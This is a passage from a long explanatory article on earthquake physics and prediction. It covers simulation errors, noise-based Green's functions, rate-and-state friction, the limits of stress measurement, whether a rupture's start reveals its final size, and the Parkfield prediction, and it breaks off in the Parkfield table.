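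One cause is small-scale structure in the rock. Rock scatters a wave most strongly when the rock's stiffness varies over distances similar to the wavelength. In hard rock, an S wave of 0.1 hertz is 33 kilometres long, and one of 5 hertz is 660 metres long. The longer wave passes almost unchanged through a 500-metre body of stiffer or softer rock, but the shorter one bends and scatters. Maps of wave speed rarely show features that small.

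Hu and colleagues tried to make up for this by adding random variations to their map. In one case, they varied the wave speed by about 5 percent over distances of up to 5 kilometres. Averaged over the region, peak velocities and durations increased by less than 10 percent. At individual sites, the typical change was between 20 and 41 percent, and it grew with frequency. But the variations did not significantly improve the match with recordings, as one would expect if they were roughly the right size but in the wrong places.

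Soft soil causes larger errors. Waves slow down when they pass from rock into soil, and their amplitude has to grow for them to carry the same energy. If the soil has an S-wave speed of 250 metres per second and two-thirds of the density of hard rock, and no energy is lost, the ground velocity grows by a factor of about 4.5. Soil also resonates. A layer of thickness H and wave speed β amplifies waves most strongly near the frequency

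f = β / (4H)

If seismic waves travel through soil at 250 metres per second, a layer 20 metres deep resonates at 3.1 hertz and one 15 metres deep at 4.2 hertz. To predict shaking at these frequencies, a modeller has to know the soil depth to within a few metres at every site. At 0.1 hertz the wavelength in the soil is 2.5 kilometres, so a 5-metre error in depth has little effect.

Even when modellers know that soil is soft, they often leave it out to save computing time. Hu and colleagues estimate that lowering the minimum S-wave speed from 500 to 200 metres per second would make a simulation need about 40 times as much computing. They used a correction that needs less computing, and it raised the peak velocity at one site in the Los Angeles Basin by up to 32 percent. CyberShake's minimum is 400 metres per second. Callaghan and colleagues think this is probably why their hazard estimates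 right beside San Francisco Bay, where much of the ground is soft, are lower than those of statistical models.

Under strong shaking, soil no longer deforms in proportion to the force on it and absorbs more energy, so its behaviour in small earthquakes does not reliably show how it will behave in large ones. *Performance evaluation of the USGS Velocity model for the San Francisco Bay* (Pinilla Ramos, Pitarka and colleagues, 2023) lists this soil behaviour among the main uncertainties in simulations, along with the map of the rock and the description of the earthquake source.

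### Green's functions from background noise

It is also possible to measure a Green's function without a map of the rock. Wind and ocean waves keep the ground vibrating faintly all the time. Suppose that some of this vibration passes station A and reaches station B 30 seconds later. If a(t) and b(t) are the two recordings, one can shift b by a time s, multiply it by a and take the average:

C(s) = average of a(t) × b(t + s)

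At a shift of 30 seconds, the two recordings tend to rise and fall together, so the average product is large. At shifts that match no wave path, the positive and negative products cancel. With long enough recordings, C(s) approximates the Green's function from A to B.

Prieto and Beroza (2008), in *Earthquake Ground Motion Prediction Using the Ambient Seismic Field*, used this method to predict the shaking recorded in the Los Angeles Basin during a magnitude 5.1 earthquake. The method is especially useful for the southern San Andreas Fault because, as Prieto and Beroza point out, no recent earthquake there was large enough to test simulations of waves travelling from the fault.

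The noise acts like a push on the surface, whereas an earthquake is slip at depth. Denolle, Dunham and colleagues worked out how to correct for this difference (*Ground Motion Prediction of Realistic Earthquake Sources Using the Ambient Seismic Field*, 2013). They compared the corrected seismograms with recordings of four moderate earthquakes and found that the corrections clearly improved the predictions.

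In *Strong ground motion prediction using virtual earthquakes*, the same team (Denolle, Dunham and colleagues, 2014) then applied the method to large earthquakes that have not happened yet. They placed seismometers along the San Andreas Fault and used the noise to measure Green's functions between them and stations around Los Angeles. They used recordings of two earthquakes, of magnitudes 5.4 and 5.1, to set the overall strength of the predictions. For each of 96 simulated magnitude 7.15 ruptures from CyberShake, they added up the shaking from patches of fault one kilometre square and compared the total with CyberShake's own prediction.

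Both methods predict that the sediments under Los Angeles will strongly amplify slow waves. In the noise-based predictions, peak velocities there average about three times those in the surrounding area, and they are higher if the rupture runs towards the city. Given the same slip, however, the noise-based method predicts stronger shaking than the other method at most sites, especially in the basin, although the two agree closely at a few.

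We won't know which method is more accurate until a large earthquake happens. CyberShake could have errors in its map of the rock. The noise-based method uses two earthquakes to set the overall strength of the shaking, and using only one of them changes the predicted peak velocity by up to 10 centimetres per second. For comparison, the average horizontal peak in downtown Los Angeles is as high as 36 centimetres per second. Both methods also assume that the soil obeys Hooke's law, so Denolle and colleagues expect their figures to be too high.

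### How much recorded shaking varies

Most hazard calculations rely on ground-motion models, which are formulas that statisticians and engineers fit to recordings of past earthquakes. A typical one has the form

ln(shaking) = f(magnitude, distance, type of ground) + error

The error has a standard deviation of about 0.6 to 0.7 in natural logarithms, which is a factor of e^0.6 ≈ 1.8 to e^0.7 ≈ 2.0. If a model with a standard deviation of 0.65 predicts a peak acceleration of 20 percent of gravity at a site, the real value will be between 10 and 38 percent about two times in three. About one time in twenty, it will be below 5 or above 73 percent.

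The error has several causes. Some earthquakes shake the ground harder than others of the same magnitude, often because they have a larger stress drop, the fall in shear stress on the fault during the earthquake. Some sites always shake harder than the formula predicts because of the ground beneath them. The rest depends on the path of the waves and the details of the slip. Reasonable standard deviations for these contributions are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.45. If they are independent, their squares add up:

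√(0.35² + 0.35² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.67

If instruments at a site have recorded enough earthquakes, engineers can measure how shaking there differs from the average and correct for it. This removes one of the 0.35 terms and lowers the total standard deviation to 0.57, so the factor falls from about 1.95 to 1.77. Models that also correct for particular paths and source areas can reduce the original standard deviation by about a third, to around 0.45, or a factor of 1.6. At a site without recordings, the correction is unknown, so the uncertainty remains.

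Simulations can supply some of these corrections and can be checked against ground-motion models. Meng (2025) found in *Validation of Two New CyberShake Studies in California* that CyberShake's typical shaking in southern California agrees well with ground-motion models at periods of 2, 5 and 10 seconds. In northern California, the simulated shaking is much stronger than in the models at 2 seconds and slightly stronger at 5.

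Meng attributes most of this excess to ruptures that run towards the sites and concentrate their waves there. The effect depends on rupture speed, which the modellers have to assume, and a small change in that speed makes the shaking noticeably more concentrated. In their presentation, Callaghan and colleagues put the average rupture speed at 0.75 times the local S-wave speed in the northern study and 0.71 times in the southern one. For a 100-kilometre rupture in hard rock, going from 0.71 to 0.75 shortens the time over which S waves reach a site just beyond the far end from 12.4 seconds to 10.1.

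### Predicting the effects of an earthquake under way

Once an earthquake has started, instruments can measure its source, which modellers would otherwise have to assume. Early warning systems use these measurements to give a few seconds to more than a minute of notice, according to Scientific American.

Warning time depends mostly on distance from the earthquake, so the places that shake hardest tend to get the least. Suppose the nearest seismometer is 20 kilometres from the hypocentre. The P wave reaches it after about 3.5 seconds, and processing and sending the alert take another 5. A city 100 kilometres away gets the alert after 8.5 seconds and the S wave after 30, which leaves 21.5 seconds to take cover. A town 25 kilometres away feels the S wave after 7.6 seconds, before the alert arrives.

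A large earthquake may also still be growing when the alert goes out. A rupture like the one in ShakeOut that spreads at 2.8 kilometres per second covers only 28 of its 300 kilometres in the first 10 seconds. If the slip is the same everywhere, the fault has by then released 9 percent of the final seismic moment, which corresponds to magnitude 7.1 rather than 7.8. The system can measure only the slip that has already happened, so it has to update its estimate as the rupture continues.

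Tsunami warnings have a similar problem. Current systems usually estimate an earthquake's magnitude and location from seismic waves and then assume a simple pattern of slip. In *Real-time Bayesian inference at extreme scale*, Henneking, Camier and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 2024 earthquake off Cape Mendocino, California, that prompted evacuation alerts to five million people but caused no tsunami.

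Henneking and colleagues propose measuring the source more directly. They built what they call a digital twin, a computer model that takes in live measurements, for the Cascadia subduction zone. This 1,000-kilometre fault system lies off the coast between northern California and British Columbia. Pressure sensors on the seafloor would record the water's response to an earthquake. The model would work backwards to find how the seafloor had moved, then forwards to predict the height of the waves. In simplified form, the two steps are

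d = Fm + noise

q = Gm

Here m is the motion of the seafloor, d is the pressure data and q is the predicted wave height. F and G come from the equations for waves in the ocean, which are linear, like the equation for waves in rock. Many motions could fit the data, so the method calculates how probable each one is and gives a range for the wave heights as well as a best estimate.

The model has just over a billion unknowns, because it represents the speed of the seafloor at 2.4 million points in each of 420 seconds. Henneking and colleagues estimate that standard methods would take 50 years on 512 graphics processors to find the most probable motion. They avoid most of this work by using the fact that if the seafloor moves one second later, the sensors record the same pressure one second later. They therefore need only one long simulation for each sensor and one for each place where they want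 a forecast. They can run all of these in advance, which takes 538 hours. When an earthquake happens, the remaining calculation takes less than 0.2 seconds.

Henneking and colleagues have so far tested the method on artificial data. They simulated a magnitude 8.7 earthquake, calculated the pressure at 600 hypothetical sensors, added 1 percent noise, and used the result to recover the seafloor motion and the wave heights at 21 places. They used the same ocean equations to make the data and to interpret them, so the test could not reveal errors in the equations. Few of these sensors exist, which they name as the main limit. The test also used seven minutes of pressure data. In a real emergency, collecting those data would take far longer than the calculation, and the first destructive waves can reach a nearby coast in under ten minutes.

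### The unknown slip

Before an earthquake, no instrument can measure its slip, and every prediction of the shaking depends on a guess. This matters most close to the fault. Suppose a fault has 25 equal patches, and the slip on each is independently uncertain by 50 percent. A site right beside one patch gets most of its motion from that patch, so its predicted motion is also uncertain by about 50 percent. At a distant site, if the waves are slow enough for the contributions of all the patches to add up, many of the errors cancel and the uncertainty is only

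50 / √25 = 10 percent

In practice, neighbouring patches tend to slip by similar amounts, so fewer of the errors cancel. Distance also reduces the errors less for fast vibrations, because waves from different patches arrive at different times.

A better map of the rock would improve the Green's function from each patch to the site, but a modeller would still have to multiply it by an unknown amount of slip. Shaking also depends on the direction of the rupture. Denolle and colleagues found that the same slip on the San Andreas can produce about three times the peak velocity in Los Angeles if the rupture starts at the southern end of the fault segment and runs towards the city instead of away from it.

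Some modellers add a law of friction and calculate the slip instead of choosing it. *Long‐period ground motions from dynamic rupture simulations of large earthquakes* (2025) applies this method to the Hayward, Calaveras and Rodgers Creek faults near San Francisco, which are likely to produce a large earthquake in the coming decades, though nobody knows what it will look like. The calculated slip depends on the stress that the modellers assume at the start, which nobody can measure across the whole fault.

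## How a fault begins to slip and what one would need to know

Conservation of momentum holds whether a fault is stuck or slipping, so it can't determine when slip begins. The timing depends on friction and on how close the stress on each part of the fault is to the maximum that friction can resist. The laws of friction come from experiments on small pieces of rock.

### Friction as a boundary condition

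A book on a tilted board poses the same problem. It stays still as long as friction cancels the part of its weight that pulls it down the slope. At a tilt of 20 degrees, Newton's second law requires a friction force equal to 36 percent of the force pressing the book against the board. The law doesn't determine whether these two surfaces can supply that much, so someone has to slide the book along the board to find out. If the limit is 40 percent, the book slips at about 22 degrees.

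On a fault, the wave equation applies to the rock on both sides. The two sides push on each other with equal and opposite forces, but they can move by different amounts, and the difference is the slip. This adds an unknown at every point of the fault. Friction supplies the missing equation. Wherever the fault is slipping,

shear stress = f × (normal stress − fluid pressure)

Here f is the coefficient of friction, normal stress is the pressure of one side of the fault on the other, and fluid pressure is the pressure of the water between them, which pushes them apart. The difference in brackets is the effective normal stress, σ_n. Mathematicians call an equation that holds only on a surface a boundary condition.

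The friction condition depends on the total stress, whereas the wave equation depends only on changes in stress. Suppose a patch of fault slips when the stress on it reaches 10 megapascals (MPa), and a nearby earthquake adds 1 MPa. The patch will slip if the stress was already 9 MPa, but stay stuck if it was 5 MPa.

### Rate-and-state friction

School physics gives a surface two coefficients of friction, a higher one at rest and a lower one in motion. In experiments on rock, the change from one to the other takes a small amount of slip, and surfaces that stop moving slowly regain their strength. Rate-and-state friction describes both effects. Ito, Kano and Nagao (2021), in *Adjoint-based uncertainty quantification for inhomogeneous friction on a slow-slipping fault*, attribute its two equations to James Dieterich (1979) and Andy Ruina (1983). In the form that Zaccagnino and Pozzi (2026),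 in *Critical slip distance on rough faults*, describe as the most common, they are

τ = σ_n [f₀ + a ln(V/V₀) + b ln(V₀θ/D_c)]

dθ/dt = 1 − Vθ/D_c

τ is the shear stress, V is the sliding speed, and f₀ is the coefficient of friction during steady sliding at a reference speed V₀. The state variable θ is roughly the average age of the tiny contacts where the two surfaces touch. D_c is the distance the surfaces must slide to replace those contacts with new ones. If the surfaces are still, θ grows by one second every second and friction slowly rises. If they slide steadily, each contact lasts for a time D_c/V.

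The constants a and b have opposite effects. If a is 0.010 and b is 0.014, a sudden tenfold increase in sliding speed immediately raises the coefficient of friction by 0.010 × ln 10, or 0.023. Then, as the surfaces slide about D_c, younger and weaker contacts replace the old ones, and the coefficient falls by 0.014 × ln 10, or 0.032. The net fall is 0.009, which reduces the fault's strength by 0.9 MPa if the effective normal stress is 100 MPa.

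For steady sliding, the two equations reduce to

f = f₀ + (a − b) ln(V/V₀)

If a is larger than b, friction increases with slip speed and counters any acceleration, so the fault creeps. If b is larger than a, the fault weakens as it slips faster, and an earthquake is possible.

Researchers also use another equation for θ, the slip law, in which contacts change only while the surfaces slide. Both equations come from fitting experimental data.

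### How large a patch must slip

Even if b is larger than a, slip doesn't always run away. To see why, picture a block on a table that someone pulls with a spring, moving the far end slowly and steadily. Let k be the stiffness of the spring, measured as the change in stress on the block for each metre of stretch. Suppose the block speeds up by a factor of e and gets ahead of the spring by a distance D_c. Friction falls by σ_n(b − a), and the pull of the spring falls by kD_c. If the spring loses more, the block slows down again. If friction loses more, the leftover force speeds the block up, which weakens friction further. The dividing line is the critical stiffness,

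k_c = σ_n(b − a)/D_c

*Nucleation of frictional slip* (2022) sets out a formal stability analysis that gives the same expression. A block that slides smoothly when pulled by a stiff rod will stick and jerk when pulled by a rubber band.

On a fault, the surrounding rock acts as the spring. If a patch of length L slips by a distance D, it strains the rock around it by about D/L. The stress on the patch therefore falls by about μD/L, where μ is the rigidity, and the stiffness is μ/L. Large patches are softer than small ones. Setting μ/L equal to k_c gives the length above which slip can run away:

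L_c = μD_c / [σ_n(b − a)]

With a rigidity of 30 GPa, an effective normal stress of 100 MPa and a b − a of 0.004, L_c is 0.75 metres if D_c is 10 micrometres and 750 metres if D_c is 1 centimetre.

The formula is only a rough guide. *Fault volume digital twin to reproduce the full slip spectrum* (2025) lists several alternatives, including one by Dieterich that uses b instead of b − a. With b at 0.014, it gives 0.21 metres instead of 0.75. *Critical nucleation length for accelerating frictional slip* (Aldam, Weikamp and Spatschek, 2017) derives a length that depends on the same quantities in the same way but is considerably larger. These differences matter much less than the uncertainty in D_c, which in this example changes the answer by a factor of 1,000.

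Laboratory experiments give a D_c of 1 to 100 micrometres, while seismologists infer centimetres to metres for real earthquakes. For the 2025 Myanmar earthquake, which broke about 450 kilometres of the Sagaing Fault, the value was about 3 metres at the surface. Zaccagnino and Pozzi point out that part of the gap comes from different definitions. Experimenters measure the slip needed to adjust to a modest change in speed, while seismologists measure the slip over which a fault finishes weakening. They think a gap of several orders of magnitude would remain even with a common definition.

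Zaccagnino and Pozzi explain the gap by the roughness of faults. In their theory, two rough surfaces lock together like pieces of a jigsaw, and D_c is the distance they must slide to free the largest bump involved. A larger rupture involves larger bumps, so

D_c = (C/2f) × l^(2/3)

where C measures roughness and l is the size of the area slipping at one time. For the Myanmar earthquake they use a C of 0.003, a friction coefficient of 0.2 and an l of 10 kilometres, and get 3.5 metres. The agreement is less impressive than it looks. They give a range of 0.001 to 0.01 for C on large faults, which would allow anything from 1.2 to 12 metres.

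A D_c of 3 metres can't apply where an earthquake starts, because the formula for L_c would then give a patch 225 kilometres long, far larger than most earthquakes. In Zaccagnino and Pozzi's theory, the D_c that seismologists measure is the value for the largest bump the earthquake broke, not the one at its starting point. The value at the starting point could be as small as the laboratory figure or much larger.

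A larger starting patch should be easier to detect, but even a 750-metre patch would be hard to spot. If it slipped by 1 centimetre at a depth of 10 kilometres, the ground above would move by only about 5 micrometres, far less than the few millimetres that satellite positioning can detect.

### When the fault will slip

In the simplest model of timing, stress rises steadily until it reaches the fault's strength:

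time left = (strength − stress) / (rise in stress per year)

Suppose stress on a fault builds up by 3 MPa over 22 years, about the average interval between moderate earthquakes at Parkfield. That is 0.136 MPa a year. If the fault's strength is 30 MPa and the stress is now 28.5 MPa, the fault will slip in 11 years. An error of 1 MPa in either number shifts the date by about 7 years, so the fault could slip in anywhere from 4 to 18 years. To predict the date to within a week, one would need to know the gap between stress and strength to within 0.0026 MPa, about one ten-thousandth of the strength.

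A 1 percent error in the stiffness of rock changes the calculated travel time of a seismic wave by half a percent, but here a 1 percent error in the fault's strength changes the predicted date of slip by more than 2 years out of 11. The date is more sensitive because it depends on the gap between the fault's strength and the stress on it. That gap is much smaller than either quantity, so a small percentage error in either one causes a large percentage error in the gap.

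Rate-and-state friction complicates this further, because a fault's strength depends on how long it has been still and how fast it is creeping. Gualandi, Faranda and colleagues found in *Stochastic Chaos and Predictability in Laboratory Earthquakes* (2022) that stress variations of less than 1 percent altered the timing of slip in the laboratory. They list other earthquakes, rising magma, weather, tides and human activity as possible sources of disturbances of 0.01 to 0.1 MPa on real faults. In the example above, a lasting change of that size would move the date by four weeks to nine months.

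### What instruments can measure

Satellite positioning and radar measure how the ground moves, and from this geophysicists can work out which parts of a fault are stuck and how fast strain is building up. The deeper the fault, the blurrier the result. Suppose the slip on a fault 10 kilometres down alternates between more and less than average, in a pattern that repeats every 10 kilometres. By the time the effect reaches the surface, it has faded by a factor of roughly

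e^(2π) ≈ 500

so differences of 1 metre in slip become differences of about 2 millimetres in the movement of the ground. If the pattern repeats every 5 kilometres, the factor is about 290,000, and the differences shrink to a few micrometres. Seismic waves don't fade in this way, but a stuck fault doesn't emit any.

Surface measurements do constrain how much slip a fault has yet to release. According to *On predictability of slip, rupture geometry, and speed*, a study of the Myanmar earthquake, the Sagaing Fault takes up 16 to 24 millimetres of plate motion a year. At those rates, 2 metres of unreleased slip would take 83 to 125 years to accumulate. The date of the earthquake would still depend on how much could accumulate before the fault slipped.

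Small earthquakes show where a fault is active. Near Parkfield, some patches repeatedly produce almost identical earthquakes of about magnitude 2. *Scientific Drilling Into the San Andreas Fault Zone* (Zoback, Hickman and Ellsworth, 2011) reports that the repeats happen in the same place to within 10 metres. Recordings of an earthquake also show how much the stress fell, but not how high it was before the earthquake.

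Recordings of large earthquakes leave out much detail. *Dynamic restrengthening and fault heterogeneity explain megathrust earthquake complexity* compares a simulation of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan with slip reconstructed from data. In the simulation, parts of the fault slipped repeatedly, more often than the two or three times most reconstructions show. The paper suggests the reconstructions miss brief pulses of slip because they lose detail at periods shorter than 30 seconds.

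Stress is much harder to measure. *Under pressure* (2026), an article from the European Geosciences Union, explains that most measurements of stress are really measurements of strain. Boreholes allow more direct methods, such as hydraulic fracturing. Engineers pump fluid into a short stretch of the hole until the rock cracks, and the pressure needed to hold the crack open gives the smallest of the three main stresses.

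The most ambitious such borehole, the San Andreas Fault Observatory at Depth (SAFOD) near Parkfield, crosses the fault at a depth of 2.7 kilometres, according to USGS's *SAFOD Deep Drillhole*. The drillers found a damaged zone about 200 metres wide, containing bands of very weak rock 2 to 3 metres across. Two of these bands were still creeping and bent the steel lining of the hole. The team recovered rock from both, and found neither very high fluid pressure nor heat from friction. The lack of heat fits earlier measurements, which implied that the shear stress on the fault is only about a fifth of what the neighbouring rock could resist.

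SAFOD is a hole about 20 centimetres wide in a section of fault that mostly creeps. It reaches the fault near the top of the depth range, 2 to 12 kilometres, where the small earthquakes occur. If stress varies from one kilometre to the next, sampling a fault 300 kilometres long and 16 kilometres deep would take 4,800 such holes, most of them much deeper. In *A way to synchronize models with seismic faults for earthquake forecasting*, González, Vázquez-Prada and colleagues contrast this with meteorology, where forecasters measure the atmosphere every day at many places and heights.

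Geophysicists can also estimate stress indirectly, but the estimates are rough. Fialko (2023), in *Estimation of Absolute Stress in the Hypocentral Region*, used the angles between small faults near Ridgecrest, California, where two large earthquakes happened in 2019. In theory, compressed rock slips most easily on two sets of faults that cross at an angle that depends on friction. The angle is about 68 degrees for a friction coefficient of 0.4 and 59 degrees for 0.6. Fialko estimated a coefficient between these two values and an average shear stress of 25 to 40 MPa. At the loading rate in the example above, stress would take 110 years to rise from the bottom of that range to the top.

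Lambert and Lapusta, in *Absolute stress levels in models of low-heat faults*, describe evidence that shear stress on major faults like the San Andreas is about 10 MPa or less, although one would expect rock at those depths to resist about 100 MPa.

The table compares the accuracy needed to predict the time of an earthquake to within a year with what is known now. It assumes the same loading rate, an effective normal stress of 100 MPa and a friction coefficient of 0.6.

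| Quantity | Error that shifts the date by one year | Current knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Shear stress | 0.14 MPa | 25 to 40 MPa on average at Ridgecrest (Fialko) |
| Coefficient of friction | 0.0014 | 0.4 to 0.6 at Ridgecrest (Fialko) |
| Fluid pressure | 0.23 MPa | Measurements in a few boreholes |

Researchers can also try to infer friction from how a fault moves. Ito and colleagues worked on this for a fault in southwestern Japan that slips slowly for about a year at a time, every six or seven years. They call direct measurement of friction at the fault's depth "nearly impossible". Their model divides the fault into 3,000 squares, each with its own a, b and D_c, which makes 9,000 unknown values. Each square is 2 kilometres across, larger than the starting patch in either of the examples above.

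### How slip spreads and stops

Slip lowers the stress on the patch that moves and raises it just beyond the edges. If the extra stress overcomes friction there, the rupture grows. For a rupture of length L that lowers the stress by Δτ, the energy available to break each square metre of new fault is roughly

energy = Δτ² L / μ

With a stress drop of 3 MPa, a rupture 1 kilometre long has about 0.3 million joules per square metre available to extend it, and one 10 kilometres long has about 3 million. A strong patch that absorbs 1 million joules per square metre would stop the shorter rupture but not the longer one.

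If every part of a fault were the same, a rupture that passed a certain size would continue to the end of the fault. Real ruptures stop because faults vary. A rupture may run into a section that an earlier earthquake has already relieved of stress, or one where a is larger than b. In Zaccagnino and Pozzi's theory, faults also have bumps of all sizes, and a rupture may stop at one that is too steep to climb.

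In a very simple model by González and colleagues, a fault is a row of cells, each either loaded or empty. At every step, one unit of stress lands on a random cell and loads it if it was empty. When the first cell becomes loaded, it breaks, and the rupture runs along the row until it meets an empty cell. Every earthquake starts the same way, and its size depends only on how many consecutive cells after the first were already loaded. Someone who could see the whole row would therefore know the size in advance, but the first cell alone gives no information about it.

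The model also suggests a way around the lack of measurements. González and colleagues made other copies of the model reproduce the original's ruptures, so that the loaded cells in the copies partly matched those in the original. They could then use the copies to forecast most of the original's largest earthquakes. However, they knew the model's rules exactly, which nobody does for a real fault.

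*The diversity of the physics of earthquakes* notes that in many earthquakes slip is fairly small near the hypocentre, and the largest slip comes later and far away. This suggests that an earthquake starts at a weak spot and grows only if conditions elsewhere allow it.

The Ridgecrest earthquakes are a well-recorded example. According to *Cascading and pulse-like ruptures during the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes*, the magnitude 6.5 earthquake released half its moment on one fault and then triggered slip on a second fault that crosses the first. The whole earthquake lasted about 10 seconds. Earthquakes of up to magnitude 5.4 continued around both faults for 34 hours. Then one kept growing and reached magnitude 7.1. It started on a segment where the magnitude 6.5 earthquake had raised the stress by an estimated 0.2 MPa.

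### Whether the start reveals the final size

If the size of an earthquake depends on what the rupture meets along the way, it should be hard to predict from the first few seconds. Seismologists have argued about this for decades. In the preslip model, slip spreads slowly over a patch of the fault before it accelerates rapidly, and a larger patch leads to a larger earthquake. In the cascade model, small and large earthquakes start identically, and local stress and barriers determine which ones grow.

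Simple versions of rate-and-state friction favour the cascade model, because L_c depends only on properties of the rock and the fault, not on the size of the coming earthquake. *Dynamics of earthquake nucleation process represented by the Burridge-Knopoff model* (Ueda, Morimoto and colleagues, 2014) simulated a chain of blocks and springs with this kind of friction and found that the size of the starting patch hardly depended on how large the earthquake became.

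Satoshi Ide, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, tested the idea on real earthquakes. In 2019 he reported a search through 15 years of records of about 100,000 earthquakes off northeastern Japan. He looked for pairs in which a large earthquake (above magnitude 4.5) and a small one (below 4.0) had started within about 100 metres of each other, and compared their first waves. The waves were extremely similar in 80 pairs and very similar in 390. "We cannot tell the magnitude of an earthquake from initial seismic observations," he said in a statement from the university that year. Lu, Ide and Yue later reported signs of the same behaviour in California, in *Feature of cascading rupture frequently observed in Northern California*.

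Ide's pairs show that a large earthquake can start exactly like a small one. Some kinds of start may still lead to large earthquakes more often than others.

For larger earthquakes, researchers mostly study the moment rate, which is the seismic moment released each second. *The hidden simplicity of subduction megathrust earthquakes*, a 2017 paper by Meier, Ampuero and Heaton, examined earthquakes of magnitude 7 and above. The typical moment rate rises in a straight line and then falls, forming a rough triangle whose shape is the same for earthquakes of different sizes. If the triangle is symmetrical, the fault has released half the moment by the peak. Doubling the moment adds ⅔ log₁₀ 2, or 0.2, to the magnitude. So while the rate is still rising, a seismologist knows that the final magnitude will be at least 0.2 above the current one, but not how large it will be.

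Melgar and Hayes (2019), in *Characterizing large earthquakes before rupture is complete*, reached a different conclusion. They calculated how quickly the moment rate grew in more than 3,000 earthquakes. After 2 seconds, this growth rate showed little relation to final magnitude. After 5 to 10 seconds, earthquakes that ended up larger were, on average, growing faster. They found a similar pattern in satellite positioning data from 12 earthquakes of magnitude 7.1 to 9.1, in which the very largest could be distinguished after about 10 seconds. They proposed that all ruptures start chaotically and then settle into a moving pulse of slip, which is wider in larger earthquakes.

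Meier, Ampuero and colleagues argued in *Apparent earthquake rupture predictability* (2021) that the trend in moment rates came from the method. An earthquake that lasts 15 seconds is already weakening after 10, so averaging its growth over 20 seconds makes it look slow. Keeping only the smaller earthquakes that last long enough also biases the result, because those are unusually slow. When they removed the invalid estimates, the trend disappeared except in the first few seconds of the smallest earthquakes, where the data are doubtful. A much weaker trend remained among earthquakes of similar duration, but current data cannot confirm it.

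Münchmeyer, Leser and Tilmann (2022), in *A probabilistic view on rupture predictability*, asked whether the start of an earthquake changes the probability that it will become large. They trained one neural network to estimate the probability of each final magnitude from the moment rate so far, and another to estimate it from about 750,000 recordings of P waves. Both gave nearly the same probabilities for small and large earthquakes until about half the rupture was over. In the moment-rate data, earthquakes of magnitude 7.0 to 7.5 became distinguishable after about 8 seconds, and those of 8.0 to 8.5 after 25 to 40 seconds. Even after the halfway point, the networks could not predict whether the rupture would break another strong patch and start growing again.

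If this is right, all growing ruptures that have reached the same magnitude have the same chance of reaching a higher one. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so a rupture that has reached magnitude 6 and is still growing would have about a 10 percent chance of reaching 7 and a 1 percent chance of reaching 8.

Münchmeyer and colleagues used recordings from distant stations, where waves above about 1 hertz have mostly faded, so they could have missed a signal that only nearby instruments pick up. They also didn't test satellite positioning data. Goldberg, Melgar and Bock (*Seismogeodetic P‐wave Amplitude*, 2019) combined positioning data with recordings from nearby seismometers for 14 earthquakes around Japan and found that the strength of the first P waves did not reliably predict magnitude. This is evidence against a signal at the very start, but not against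 Melgar and Hayes's claim about what happens 10 seconds later.

In a more recent theory, the start of a rupture gives some information about the earthquake's final size. According to *Earthquakes big and small* (2024), a rupture that breaks out over a small area grows relatively fast at first, and small areas are more common on small fault segments. A slow start would therefore make a large earthquake more likely. Melgar and Hayes found the opposite pattern, with larger earthquakes growing faster, but over a later part of the rupture. Until someone finds an early signal that works on new earthquakes, the cascade model has the better evidence. The remaining evidence for early information is mainly positioning data from a dozen earthquakes.

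The answer limits what early warning systems can do. *Earthquake magnitude and location estimation from real time seismic waveforms* (2021) gives the largest magnitudes a system could recognise if an earthquake's size becomes clear only halfway through its rupture: about 5.7 after 1 second, 6.4 after 2, 7.0 after 4 and 7.4 after 8. The rupture in the ShakeOut scenario would take nearly a minute to reach its halfway point, and by then S waves from the hypocentre would have travelled almost 180 kilometres.

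## The Parkfield prediction and its failure

In the simplest model of earthquake timing, an earthquake happens when steadily rising stress on a fault reaches the fault's strength. The best-known test of this model was at Parkfield, California. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) predicted an earthquake of about magnitude 6 there in 1988, give or take five years. The earthquake happened in September 2004.

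### Six similar earthquakes

Parkfield lies between two very different stretches of the San Andreas Fault. To the northwest, the two sides creep past each other by about 3 centimetres a year, and little strain builds up. To the southeast, the fault is stuck and last slipped in the 1857 Fort Tejon earthquake, of magnitude about 7.9. The creep steadily loads the 20 to 25 kilometre section in between.

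Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck this section in 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. Bakun and Lindh also counted 1857, because the Fort Tejon earthquake had two foreshocks (smaller earthquakes shortly before it) that were probably near Parkfield. The five intervals are about 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, with a mean of 21.9.

The earthquakes also looked alike. Those of 1934 and 1966 started in the same place, spread southeast and reached the same magnitude, and each had a magnitude 5.1 foreshock 17 minutes earlier. Seismograms from Europe and the Americas suggested that the 1922 earthquake had the same seismic moment as these two, to within 10 to 20 percent. No seismogram shows where the 1881 and 1901 earthquakes started, so the evidence is mostly reports of how strongly people felt them. Bakun and Lindh concluded that all of them were characteristic earthquakes, meaning repeats of the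 same rupture, of the same size, on the same section of fault.

If a fault keeps repeating the same earthquake, the dates of past earthquakes show how long it takes to reload. Seismologists then don't need to measure the stress or strength kilometres underground to predict the next one.

### The 1985 model

Bakun and Lindh started from the time-predictable model, the hypothesis that the next earthquake comes when loading has restored the stress that the last one released. A larger slip takes longer to make up:

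time to next earthquake = slip in last earthquake / slip that builds up each year

This did not fit the data. The fault slipped by similar amounts in 1922 and 1934, but the next earthquake came 12 years after the first and 32 years after the second.

They therefore changed the model. Stress still rises at a constant rate, and the fault still must slip when stress reaches a fixed limit. But every earthquake now lowers the stress by the same amount, and a nearby disturbance can occasionally set one off before stress reaches the limit. With 60 centimetres of slip per earthquake and 2.8 centimetres of loading a year, the normal interval is 60 / 2.8, or about 21 years.

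In this model, one early earthquake explains both of the odd intervals. Suppose each earthquake releases 21.7 years' worth of stress. After the 1922 earthquake, the fault is 21.7 years from the limit. In June 1934 it is still 9.5 years from the limit, but something triggers an earthquake, which releases another 21.7 years' worth. The fault is now 31.2 years from the limit, which it should reach in 1965. The next earthquake came in June 1966.

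Bakun and Lindh left out 1934 and fitted a straight line to the other five dates. If n counts the earthquakes, starting with 1 for 1857, the line is

T = 21.7n + 1836.2

| n | Date of earthquake | Date on the line | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1857.0 | 1857.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1881.1 | 1879.6 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 1901.2 | 1901.3 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 1922.2 | 1923.0 | −0.8 |
| 5 (left out) | 1934.4 | 1944.7 | −10.3 |
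| 6 | 1966.5 | 1966.4 | +0.1 |

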